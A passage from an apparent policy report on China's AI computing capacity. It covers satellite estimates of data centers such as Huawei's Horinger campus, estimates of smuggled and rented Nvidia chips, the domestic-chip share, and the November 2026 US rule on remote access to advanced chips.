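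The cost of connecting to eastern customers can use up the savings from cheaper power. Hanso reports that a 1 Gb/s private line costs about 160,000 yuan a month, or 1.9 million yuan a year. A customer would need to run nearly 500 chips in Inner Mongolia for the savings on power to cover one such line, and sending 2 TB over it would take more than four hours. Moving west makes more financial sense for large training jobs that seldom exchange data with the east. Price differences alone do not explain why Beijing wants common scheduling, since companies could move west without it.

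A stronger explanation for why state-owned operators are building so much of the network is that this gives domestic chips a protected market. China Mobile's general manager said in September that the company would pursue domestic technology at every level, from chips to models, Xinhua reported. Private companies still want Nvidia's chips, but the government can tell China Mobile what to buy. Large, steady orders would also help chip designers pay for better software. In the meantime, users would bear some of the burden. One Chinese vendor told a Chinese financial news service, cited by udn, that many customers buy domestic machines and then struggle to run them efficiently.

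Preparation for a centrally directed AI effort is harder to rule out. To take control of the country's computing power, the government would first need to know where it was, and monitoring and common standards would make a later takeover easier. But the government would set up the same monitoring and standards if it only wanted to fill idle data centers, so they are very weak evidence of such preparation.

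Other evidence favors the more ordinary motives. The NDRC said in June that market forces would play a "decisive role" in developing the network (Zhang, 2026, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*). Bloomberg found it unclear how the state network would work with private companies' data centers, which a central AI effort would almost certainly need. Support for domestic chips and better utilization together explain most of the program, and cheap power determines much of its geography.

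### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, forecasts that China's leader will start to nationalize AI research in mid-2026. In the scenario, the country's AI companies begin to share technical insights, and almost half of China's AI computing power goes to a group led by a fictional company called DeepCent. More than 80 percent of new chips go to a "Centralized Development Zone" at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The best researchers all join the group about a year later, so that part of the forecast is still untested.

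The forecast was right that Beijing would make AI computing a national priority around this time, but the rest of what it predicted for mid-2026 does not match the public record. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meituan were still developing competing models late in the year. Huawei was also taking orders from several rival internet companies, which would be surprising if the state were sending most new chips to one site.

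The actual scale is also much smaller. DeepSeek, the closest real counterpart to DeepCent, reportedly had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. If all of them were 910Cs, they would provide about 13,000 H100e, or half a percent of the official national total, taken at face value. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, but to reach the share in the scenario it would need about a hundred times the computing power of its Huawei chips. Even the 100,000-chip domestic cluster that opened in Zhengzhou in August would be only about 4 percent of the national total if each chip matched an H100.

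A secret project could escape public notice, and if the state were diverting chips to it, that would explain the shortages at Chinese AI companies. But rapid growth in demand also explains the shortages, and it would be difficult to hide half of the country's AI computing power.

Beijing's rationing of H200 imports is the closest thing to central allocation so far. An order for private cloud companies to reserve capacity for a state project would be much stronger evidence of central allocation, as would a decision by China Mobile or China Telecom to turn away paying customers in favor of one AI developer.

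## Measuring Chinese AI data centers from outside

A large data center is hard to hide because it needs land, power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Analysts can use the images to check the capacity that Chinese companies and officials claim. But the images show only the buildings and the equipment around them, so analysts have to infer the number of chips inside.

### From satellite images to chips

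According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds data centers through news reports, satellite images and its own earlier research. It then looks for permits and company statements and uses models to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost.

Analysts estimate a data center's power use mainly from its cooling equipment, since almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The fans and cooling towers usually stand on the roof or around the building, where analysts can count and measure them. TechSpot reports that these estimates can be off by a factor of two, depending on fan speed.

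In simplified form, the remaining steps are:

H100e = power the equipment can cool × share of racks in use ÷ power per chip × H100e per chip

Power here means IT power, the power used by chips and other computing equipment. A whole facility typically needs about 1.3 times as much, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A "1 GW" data center could therefore have 1 GW for computing or about 770 MW, depending on which figure its owner quotes.

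Permits can narrow the estimate. *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, from beSpacific, describes how Epoch AI used gas turbine permits and land-use maps for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* also draws on regulatory filings. For Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI relies more on company disclosures and on the supply of Huawei chips, which limits how many the site can hold.

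Satellite images can also show whether a data center is running. Many satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored streaks. Parked cars and water vapor above the cooling towers are also signs of activity.

### Huawei's Horinger campus

Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the opening of each building as follows, with totals for the whole campus:

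| Date | Building | Campus H100e | Campus IT power | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 | 42 MW | Moving fans |
| May 2026 | 4 | 41,000 | 87 MW | Moving fans and parked cars |
| August 2026 | 5 | 81,000 | 170 MW | Moving fans |
| December 2026 | 2 | 104,000 | 216 MW | Forecast from a local government notice |
| February 2028 | 6 | 141,000 | 351 MW | Forecast from earlier construction times |

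A data center's shell can be finished long before the building adds any computing power. Building 4 lacked only a few cooling towers in February 2025, but Epoch AI did not count it as operational until May 2026. The notice for Building 2 indicated that construction had ended around September 23, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for server installation.

The 81,000 H100e in August came from about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, which summarizes Epoch AI's report on the campus. The mix averages about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip. Epoch AI inferred the mix from Huawei's chip sales, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. An error in the mix might not change the computing total much, because the 910C has twice as many dies as the 910B and should deliver similar computing power per watt.

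Xataka puts the cooling capacity of the first four buildings at 286 MW and compares this with 304 MW for the campus substation and 230 MW for the backup generators. The highest figure is only about a third above the lowest, so the power estimate is probably about right. However, all three figures describe what the campus could support, and a half-empty building could have the same substation and generators as a full one.

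The number of chips therefore depends heavily on the share of racks in use. Epoch AI assumes 76 percent, the reported rate for the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. Multiplying 286 MW by 76 percent gives 217 MW, almost exactly the table's total once Building 2 opens. If all of Huawei's racks were full, the August estimate would rise from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100e. It would fall to about 43,000 at 40 percent, which is close to the rates in some other western clusters.

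Local figures give a loose upper limit. Official documents put the New Area's AI computing at 146,000 PFLOPS, according to El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026). If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 147,000 H100e, and Huawei's campus would account for 55 percent of it.

In November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Horinger's computing capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Tennessee, is the world's largest. It has probably expanded since that comparison, and Epoch AI now counts the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100 chips there, which would make Horinger's share about 5.5 percent. Horinger has nearly 14 percent of Colossus 2's IT power, so it provides only about 40 percent as much computing capacity per megawatt as Colossus 2.

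### How the forecast for Building 6 works

Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerator cards and will use Ascend 950s. Epoch AI assumes that they will be 950DTs, each equal to about half an H100, and applies the same 76 percent occupancy:

100,000 × 0.76 × 0.51 ≈ 38,000 H100e

This is slightly more than the 37,000 in the published timeline, too small a difference to matter. Changing the assumptions has much larger effects:

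| Assumption about Building 6 | H100e added | Campus total in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 76 percent full of 950DTs | 38,000 | 142,000 |
| 40 percent full of 950DTs | 20,000 | 124,000 |
| Completely full of 950DTs | 51,000 | 155,000 |
| 76 percent full of Ascend 960s | 77,000 | 181,000 |

The last row is possible because Huawei plans to release the 960, a chip twice as fast, before the building opens. The building would also need enough power and cooling for that many 960s. But Huawei may not have enough chips. The 76,000 950DTs in the forecast are almost a quarter of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and other customers want them too.

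Epoch AI's estimates for Building 6 look odd because they imply that its newer chips deliver over 40 percent less computing per megawatt than those in Building 5. Building 6 adds 135 MW for about 37,000 H100e, while Building 5 added 83 MW for 40,000. The 950DT may use more power for its faster memory and links, but Epoch AI may also have overestimated the building's power or underestimated its computing capacity.

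The opening date is also uncertain. Epoch AI averages two estimates, one based on the roughly two years that earlier Horinger buildings took and the other on the 550 days it estimates for a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus. The Wuhu campus could reach about 151,000 H100e by December 2027, according to Xataka, so Horinger may not remain Huawei's largest site.

### Other large sites

Few other Chinese sites have estimates this detailed. News reports often give figures for what a site could hold when finished, which may be several times what it holds now.

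| Site | Planned or claimed size | Known to be operating |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger | 351 MW of IT power by early 2028 | 170 MW, with about 113,000 chips |
| Z.ai | About 1 GW | An undisclosed part |
| Zhengzhou cluster | 100,000 domestic chips | Opened in August 2026, with no confirmed count of working chips |
| DeepSeek, Ulanqab | About 1 GW, with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs | Nothing yet |
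| Envision Galaxy, Ulanqab | 800 MW to 2 GW, with room for 1 million chips | 120 to 200 MW delivered to customers |

In July, Z.ai finished a data center of about 1 GW that uses only Chinese chips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by TechNode (2026). Z.ai plans to train and develop its frontier models there. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* reports that the company had switched on only part of the site. The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* notes that the chip details come from one unnamed person and that Z.ai has not confirmed them.

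Filling the site with chips would be far harder than building it. If 1 GW is the power of the whole facility, about 770 MW would be available for computing. At Horinger's ratios, that would support some 500,000 chips, or about 370,000 H100e, which is 42 percent of the computing power Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's 2026 chips. Z.ai could also buy from other Chinese designers, but it is very unlikely to fill the site in 2026. The reports' other figure, several clusters with more than 10,000 chips each, is a better guide to what Z.ai already uses.

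The Zhengzhou claim is hard to convert into computing power without knowing which chips are there. A hundred thousand 910Bs would provide about 35,000 H100e, while the same number of 910Cs would provide about 76,000. It is also unclear whether the chips share a network fast enough for a single training run.

Huawei has made an even larger claim of this kind. Gizmochina (2025) reported that 432 of Huawei's 384-chip systems formed a cluster of 160,000 cards, which had run for more than two years without major incidents. The card count is about right for that many systems, but the two years of operation don't fit, since the 910C became Huawei's main chip only in 2025. The 160,000 figure may be the largest size the design allows, or Huawei may have been counting several sites and older equipment.

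DeepSeek is still planning a site in Inner Mongolia that would use at least 160,000 950DTs for inference, and the schedule depends on Huawei's production, according to TechNode (2026). Those chips would provide about 81,000 H100e, the same as Horinger in August, and use half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The site could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

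Envision, a Chinese green technology company, opened its Galaxy campus in the same city on August 6. It told Global Times that the site would eventually have 2 GW of capacity and could support a million graphics processors. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) calls it the world's largest single AI computing facility. SemiAnalysis researchers who visited in September reported that Envision had built 120 MW and planned 800 MW of IT capacity by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*.

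Lebanon 24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* reports that Al Jazeera's open-source unit found from satellite images that the first phase of the campus had replaced farmland and a small village in about 15 months. By then the company had delivered about 200 MW. The customers are two unnamed internet companies that might install foreign chips, so Galaxy should not count as a domestic-chip site without further evidence.

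### What the databases cover and miss

Adding up individual sites does not give a reliable national total. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues made the most systematic attempt at such a count in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They searched the web for announcements from 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to extract possible systems from more than 20,000 websites, and checked the results by hand. Two Chinese-language analysts ran additional searches. A system qualified if it was on one campus and had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading system at the time the system opened.

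The United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the dataset and China had 15 percent, a ratio of 5 to 1. But the dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. If coverage of each country could fall anywhere in that range, the true ratio could be as low as 2.5 to 1 or as high as 10 to 1.

Chinese announcements often omit the type and number of chips, or give a computing speed without the numerical precision. Some combine figures for several data centers or count racks instead of chips. Chinese owners also stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, in 2022, presumably to avoid American scrutiny and sanctions. Pilz and colleagues withheld their method for finding Chinese systems because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had lost their content or begun to carry malware. Other researchers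 have to request the method to check that part of the work.

Pilz and colleagues argue that greater secrecy has not reduced their coverage of China. They compared their data with IDC's estimates of the country's total 16-bit computing power and found that their data covered between 10 and 20 percent of it every year from 2020 to 2024. This supports their conclusion about overall coverage, but the range is wide enough to distort growth rates. Their Chinese total rose 3.5-fold in 2024 while IDC's rose 1.7-fold, because their coverage doubled from 10 to 20 percent. With constant coverage, the increase in their total would have been about 30 percent as large.

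The dataset is even less useful for measuring substitution. It includes only about 2 percent of the chips that Nvidia designed for China and about 3 percent of the Hopper chips that ByteDance reportedly owned. Many Chinese entries do not identify the chip.

The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* uses Epoch AI's data on these systems and describes its Chinese figures as lower bounds. It puts China's capacity at 359 EFLOPS in July 2025, about a third of what official growth figures imply for that September. Its figure for December 2024 is 349 EFLOPS, compared with 146 in the study by Pilz and colleagues. The two studies may have excluded different systems or used different number formats. The Federal Reserve also leaves China out of its chart of planned capacity through 2030 for lack of information, so the chart can't show whether China is falling behind.

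Epoch AI's newer satellite database has better measurements but is skewed toward large, visible sites. It covers 99 data centers, and the five largest are all American. Smaller Chinese sites and chips in rented rooms would be easier to miss. Epoch AI also counts buildings up to roughly 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them, so it may not be possible to train one model across all the chips at a large site.

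### Concentration or general growth

New data centers in Inner Mongolia could be part of a national effort to concentrate computing power, or companies could be building more everywhere. The best test is whether the largest sites' share of national capacity is growing. Horinger's 81,000 H100e are about 3 percent of China's AI computing capacity, if the official total is taken at face value. If that total only doubled by early 2028, Horinger's share would fall to 2.7 percent even after Building 6 opened.

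The regional figures don't show concentration either. Inner Mongolia's computing capacity reached 363,000 PFLOPS in August, nearly four times the level of two years earlier, according to El Español. That is roughly a doubling each year, while the official national AI total grew almost two and a half times in the latest year. The two figures cover different kinds of computing, but they aren't evidence that the region is gaining share.

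The number of projects is a poor guide to how many chips will work together, because many projects have different owners and may never share a network. The Horinger New Area has 62 data center projects at various stages. Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*, citing CNN, reports that Ulanqab plans almost 90 data centers and that the buildings there carry the names of Huawei, the video company Kuaishou and the data center operator VNET. Cheap power and a cool climate would attract all of them even if no one planned to combine their chips.

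| Observation | If computing is concentrating | If it is only growing |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sites' share of national capacity | Rises for several quarters | Stays level or falls |
| New cooling equipment and substations | Mostly at one or two campuses | At many campuses with different owners |
| Older data centers | Fans stop as operators move chips away | Most keep running |
| New generations of chips | Most go to the same few sites | Many customers install them |
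| Connections between neighboring buildings | Fast links join chips into one cluster | Each owner runs its own systems |

Satellites can help with the first three, though a stopped fan may only mean cold weather or repairs. The other two require information about deliveries and networks. Z.ai's and DeepSeek's sites could provide a clearer test over the next few years. A full 1 GW site with Horinger's ratios would hold about 14 percent of China's current official total. If two such sites filled up while most others stopped growing, that would be strong evidence of concentration.

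## Foreign computing power that China still uses

The amount of foreign computing power that Chinese companies still use is probably the best check on claims that domestic chips are replacing foreign ones. Satellite images can show how fast China is building data centers, but they can't show this. Smuggled Nvidia chips cost extra, come without Nvidia's support and expose their suppliers to prosecution in the United States. Renting chips abroad leaves a company's work subject to a foreign government's decisions. Chinese companies would have little reason to accept these drawbacks if they could buy enough domestic chips that did the same job.

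According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smuggled servers may sell for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and in one alleged case hardware worth $50 million sold for $103 million. Buyers might pay this much because Nvidia's chips are better or because all chips are scarce, but either way Chinese suppliers have not yet replaced foreign ones.

A fall in foreign use is harder to interpret, partly because one foreign source can replace another. After Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips, or about 44,000 H100e, into China by July. Demand for smuggled chips then appeared to fall when Washington lifted the restriction. Chinese companies still wanted American chips but expected to buy them legally again. Tracking legal imports, smuggled chips and rented chips together is therefore safer.

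### How much has been smuggled

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought AI chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of the AI computing power physically in China.

The estimate combines two methods. One starts with the roughly 157,000 chips (282,000 H100e) that US indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of that computing power. In one case, prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro in connection with $2.5 billion of hardware. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centers. Courts have yet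 to rule on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

Epoch AI discounts the allegations for these reasons, then scales the result up for smuggling that nobody detected. In simplified form:

Smuggled H100e = alleged H100e × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Suppose three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the chips in the smaller cases went to China. After a further cut of one-fifth for inaccurate reports, about 153,000 H100e remain. The answer then depends on the detection rate:

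| Share of smuggling detected | Smuggled H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation of this method has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about detection could account for almost all of that range. The median detection rate of 25 percent draws on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling. A newly discovered case would not necessarily justify a higher estimate, because investigators might be catching a larger share of smuggling than analysts had assumed.

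The other method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers. The number of chips per seller is much less certain, ranging from 204 to 12,000 a year for most of the period. Its median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Averaging the two methods produces a narrower interval than either produces alone. The narrower interval is justified only if the methods' errors are largely independent, but both methods use some of the same cases.

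Other estimates are similar. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk puts the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100e. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk used the think tank's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI modeled sellers in much the same way. A single news story can also change the estimates, as when ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges.

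The amount of smuggling is uncertain, but its growth is still informative. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds, from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, while their computing power tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100e. Smugglers had switched to faster chips, so counting chips alone understates the growth. Huawei's output also rose in 2025, so more domestic supply did not reduce smuggling, although the H20 restrictions gave buyers another reason to buy smuggled chips.

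### What trade records add

Customs data provide a partial check on smuggling estimates without relying on indictments. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded in server exports to China. At the Supermicro case's price of about $17,700 per H100e, that difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

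That conversion assumes that all the missing servers contained recent AI chips, but some may have been ordinary servers. Legal trade may also explain part of the gap, because importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the destination they know about. A server assembled in Malaysia and legally resold through Singapore could therefore appear as a Malaysian product in Chinese data but not as a shipment to China in Malaysian data. The gap would be stronger evidence of smuggling if it widened when Washington tightened its controls and the gap for other electronics did not.

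Chinese import records may be the more complete of the two because selling these chips is not illegal in China, but they could become less reliable now that Chinese customs officers have begun stopping H200s at the border.

Epoch AI has also used customs data to estimate that about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 ended up in China. That would be 2 million H100e if the world total is 20 million, the figure ChinaTalk uses. By ChinaTalk's figures, about 1.8 million H100e, or 9 percent, is inside China, but half of that comes from Chinese-designed chips. The two estimates roughly agree if Epoch AI's 10 percent includes domestic chips. If it covers only imports, legal and smuggled imports together would be about twice ChinaTalk's estimate.

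### China's total and the domestic share

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to 2.8 million H100e, more than an eighth of the world total, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. This includes chips they rent abroad. The components supply the four terms of the formula for the domestic share of usable computing power:

| Term | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: Chinese-designed chips | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 |
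| L: legal imports | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 |
| S: smuggled chips | 194,000 | 452,000 | 1,345,000 |
| R: chips used remotely | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 |

With the middle values, the domestic share is:

904,000 ÷ (904,000 + 460,000 + 452,000 + 1,026,000) = 32 percent

The lowest possible share combines the low value for domestic chips with the high values for everything else, and the highest does the opposite:

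- Lowest: 560,000 ÷ 4,275,000 = 13 percent
- Highest: 1,100,000 ÷ 2,289,000 = 48 percent

Even the most favorable combination of estimates leaves the domestic share below half. The four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, and if their errors are independent, a range of about 20 to 40 percent is more realistic. Using Epoch AI's higher smuggling figures changes the middle value only slightly, to 30 percent.

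Two other figures suggest that the total is roughly right. A colleague of the ChinaTalk analyst separately estimated the computing power Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The official Chinese total for the end of 2025 converts to about 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's estimate for computing power inside China is 1.4 million without smuggled chips and 1.8 million with them, but the official figure is too imprecise to show whether officials count those chips. ChinaTalk claims only that its total is correct within an order of magnitude.

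China's legal imports included about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e but have the combined memory bandwidth of nearly 1.8 million H100s. A Chinese company could therefore depend heavily on H20s to serve its users, even though those chips add little to China's total H100e.

### Counting rented chips once

The published totals cover different things, so analysts cannot simply add them:

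| Figure | H100e | Includes smuggled chips? | Includes chips rented abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's total | 2.8 million | Yes | Yes |
| Official AI total, end of 2025 | About 1.6 million | Unclear | Presumably not |
| Epoch AI's smuggling estimate | 660,000 | Counts nothing else | No |

Leaving out rented chips makes smuggling look more important. With ChinaTalk's figures for legal and domestic chips, Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is 33 percent of the computing power in China but only 22 percent of everything Chinese companies use. The second percentage is based on a total of 3.05 million H100e, in which Epoch AI's estimate replaces ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 smuggled H100e. Adding 660,000 to ChinaTalk's original total of 2.8 million would count most smuggled chips twice.

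Double counting can also happen within a single estimate. An analyst who used Malaysian chip imports to estimate rentals would include any chips that had since gone to China, and might then count them again as smuggled. The missing Megaspeed chips alone could add about 111,000 H100e this way. R should also cover only the capacity that Chinese customers use, not everything a data center could rent to either Chinese or American customers.

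R is also the term most likely to have changed since the end of 2025. If the foreign terms had stayed at their middle values, the 880,000 H100e that Huawei probably made in 2026 would have raised the domestic share from 32 to 48 percent. If Chinese companies had also rented another 2 million H100e abroad, the share would have been 31 percent, even though domestic computing power had doubled.

An increase of that size is conceivable. Jefferies thought Nvidia might lose $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue because of the November restrictions. At $17,700 per H100e, that much money would buy 2.5 million to 3.5 million H100e, about three to four times Huawei's output in 2026. The conversion is crude, and newer chips should cost less per H100e. But if Jefferies is even roughly right, Chinese companies were planning to add far more foreign computing power than Huawei could supply.

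### Remote access before November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips in other countries, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

ChinaTalk estimated rented computing power from known projects in Southeast Asia, the United States, Europe and elsewhere, then scaled the result up to allow for projects it had not found. Its median estimate was about 1 million H100e, which is more than its estimate for all Chinese-designed chips. The largest source of uncertainty was the ByteDance and Oracle project in Johor, Malaysia.

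Delays in sending data over long distances seem less likely to keep Chinese companies from using this capacity for large training runs than ChinaTalk suggests. A developer in Beijing can start a run in Malaysia and collect the finished weights without the chips exchanging data with China at every step. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that many Chinese laboratories trained their main models abroad. A better reason for caution is that the million H100e are spread over many sites, some of which may be too small for frontier training.

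### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended US export controls to this kind of rental. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which relayed a TechCrunch report, the rule took effect on November 19, days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia amid a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed.

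An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to Chinese companies. Aggregate TPP is the combined total processing performance of the chips involved. The limit also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under US arms embargoes, as well as foreign subsidiaries of all these companies. In terms of H100s, the threshold is:

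12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

This is enough for many experiments but not for frontier training. At 40 percent utilization, 758 H100s would need about 13 months to repeat the pre-training of Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which was well below the frontier.

Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among several buildings. The rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share computing resources and work as a unit, even if their only connection is digital. The rule also requires a license when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

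Chip sellers must obtain the data center's checks on its own customers, including checks for indirect Chinese ownership. If the data center refuses to provide enough information, the Bureau presumes that the seller knows about the prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. A data center that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after the sale needs its own license, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes.

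Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or they may lose access to future exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case, so the rule does not ban such rentals outright.

A separate provision requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because of the risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. In the first five countries, recipients with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files monthly reports, but the limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to them. Oracle, for example, could receive chips in Malaysia without the country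 license but would still have to check who was renting them.

The limit has an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users of online shops and social media. The data center may use the computing power only for this purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that systems designed to generate new content do not qualify. Under the exemption, ByteDance could therefore rent chips to choose videos for its users, but could not run a chatbot on the same cluster.

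### The dispute over legal authority

It is unclear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security has the power to regulate rentals. Its legal argument depends on the hardware. If a data center changes what it uses a controlled chip for, the Bureau treats the change as a "transfer" within the country, which needs authorization even if the chip never moves. The Bureau calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls."

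The Bureau's past positions make this harder to defend. WilmerHale quotes earlier guidance that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider did not ship anything to the user. The Bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would expand its authority over cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it has not become law. The Bureau's support for the bill does not prove that it lacked authority, since an agency might want a new law merely to remove doubt.

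The Bureau also claims that some rentals were already illegal. It interprets a 2023 rule as requiring exporters to have a license if a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about earlier projects "contestable". If the Bureau is right, ChinaTalk's estimate includes some computing power that was rented illegally.

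The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another part of the government write one of the Bureau's rules. WilmerHale interprets this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The Bureau is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027, and could still revise the rule.

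### Rental volume after the rule

Before November 2026, a lasting fall in Chinese rentals of chips abroad would have been good evidence of substitution, because companies were free to keep renting. Rentals will now probably fall whether or not Chinese developers still want Nvidia's chips. Under the middle estimates, losing all rented chips would raise domestic chips' share of the computing power China uses from 32 to 50 percent, but reduce the total by 36 percent.

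Rentals that continue under the rule will also be hard to interpret. Some will be for recommender systems, and others will be at unlinked data centers and stay below the threshold. According to the National Law Review, the rule does not cover data centers in the United States, so some Chinese customers might move their work there. A count limited to Southeast Asia would show that move as a loss of foreign computing power. Smuggling could also increase, as it did during the H20 restrictions.

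License decisions would be more informative than rental volume. If data centers applied for permission to serve Chinese customers and the Bureau refused, American policy would have caused the decline in rentals. If the Bureau granted licenses and the capacity stayed empty, customers had probably found something better or cheaper, or Beijing had told them not to use it. Rents for Nvidia chips inside China and the prices of smuggled ones could also help distinguish a fall in supply from a fall in demand.

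Demand for small rentals may also indicate whether Chinese companies still want Nvidia chips. Those that do would probably rent as much capacity as the threshold allows, especially for experiments. After a court decision against the rule, a quick recovery in rentals would show even more clearly that the demand had persisted.

Better data may become available, though much of it will not be public. The Bureau will receive license applications, reports on recommender systems and monthly records of chips going to American companies in the five countries. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Those disclosures could improve estimates of how many chips are in Malaysia, but they would not show how many of those chips Chinese companies use unless they also identified customers.

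## What substitution means for the durability of export controls

US export controls can last in one sense and fail in another. The rules may stay in force, keep limiting China's computing power, or keep giving Washington something to trade for Chinese concessions.

The ban on selling Nvidia's best chips to China has been in force since 2022, yet by the end of 2025 Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad. In 2026 Washington relaxed its rule on the H200, but Chinese companies gained little computing power because Beijing held back most of the chips. This also meant that Washington could get little in return for relaxing the rule. Congress may now make the controls harder to repeal by writing them into law, which would leave the president less to offer in a negotiation.

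### The argument that controls undo themselves

Critics argue that export controls undermine themselves by sending Chinese buyers to domestic chip designers, whose revenue then pays for better chips and more factories. After some years, the domestic chips are good enough for most work. The controls then limit nothing, and American companies have lost a market they used to dominate.

Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang is the best-known advocate of this view. In remarks prepared for Congress on December 1, 2026, he warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G", according to IBTimes UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake*. He argued that Huawei could use a protected home market to improve its products and establish its own technical standards, then compete abroad.

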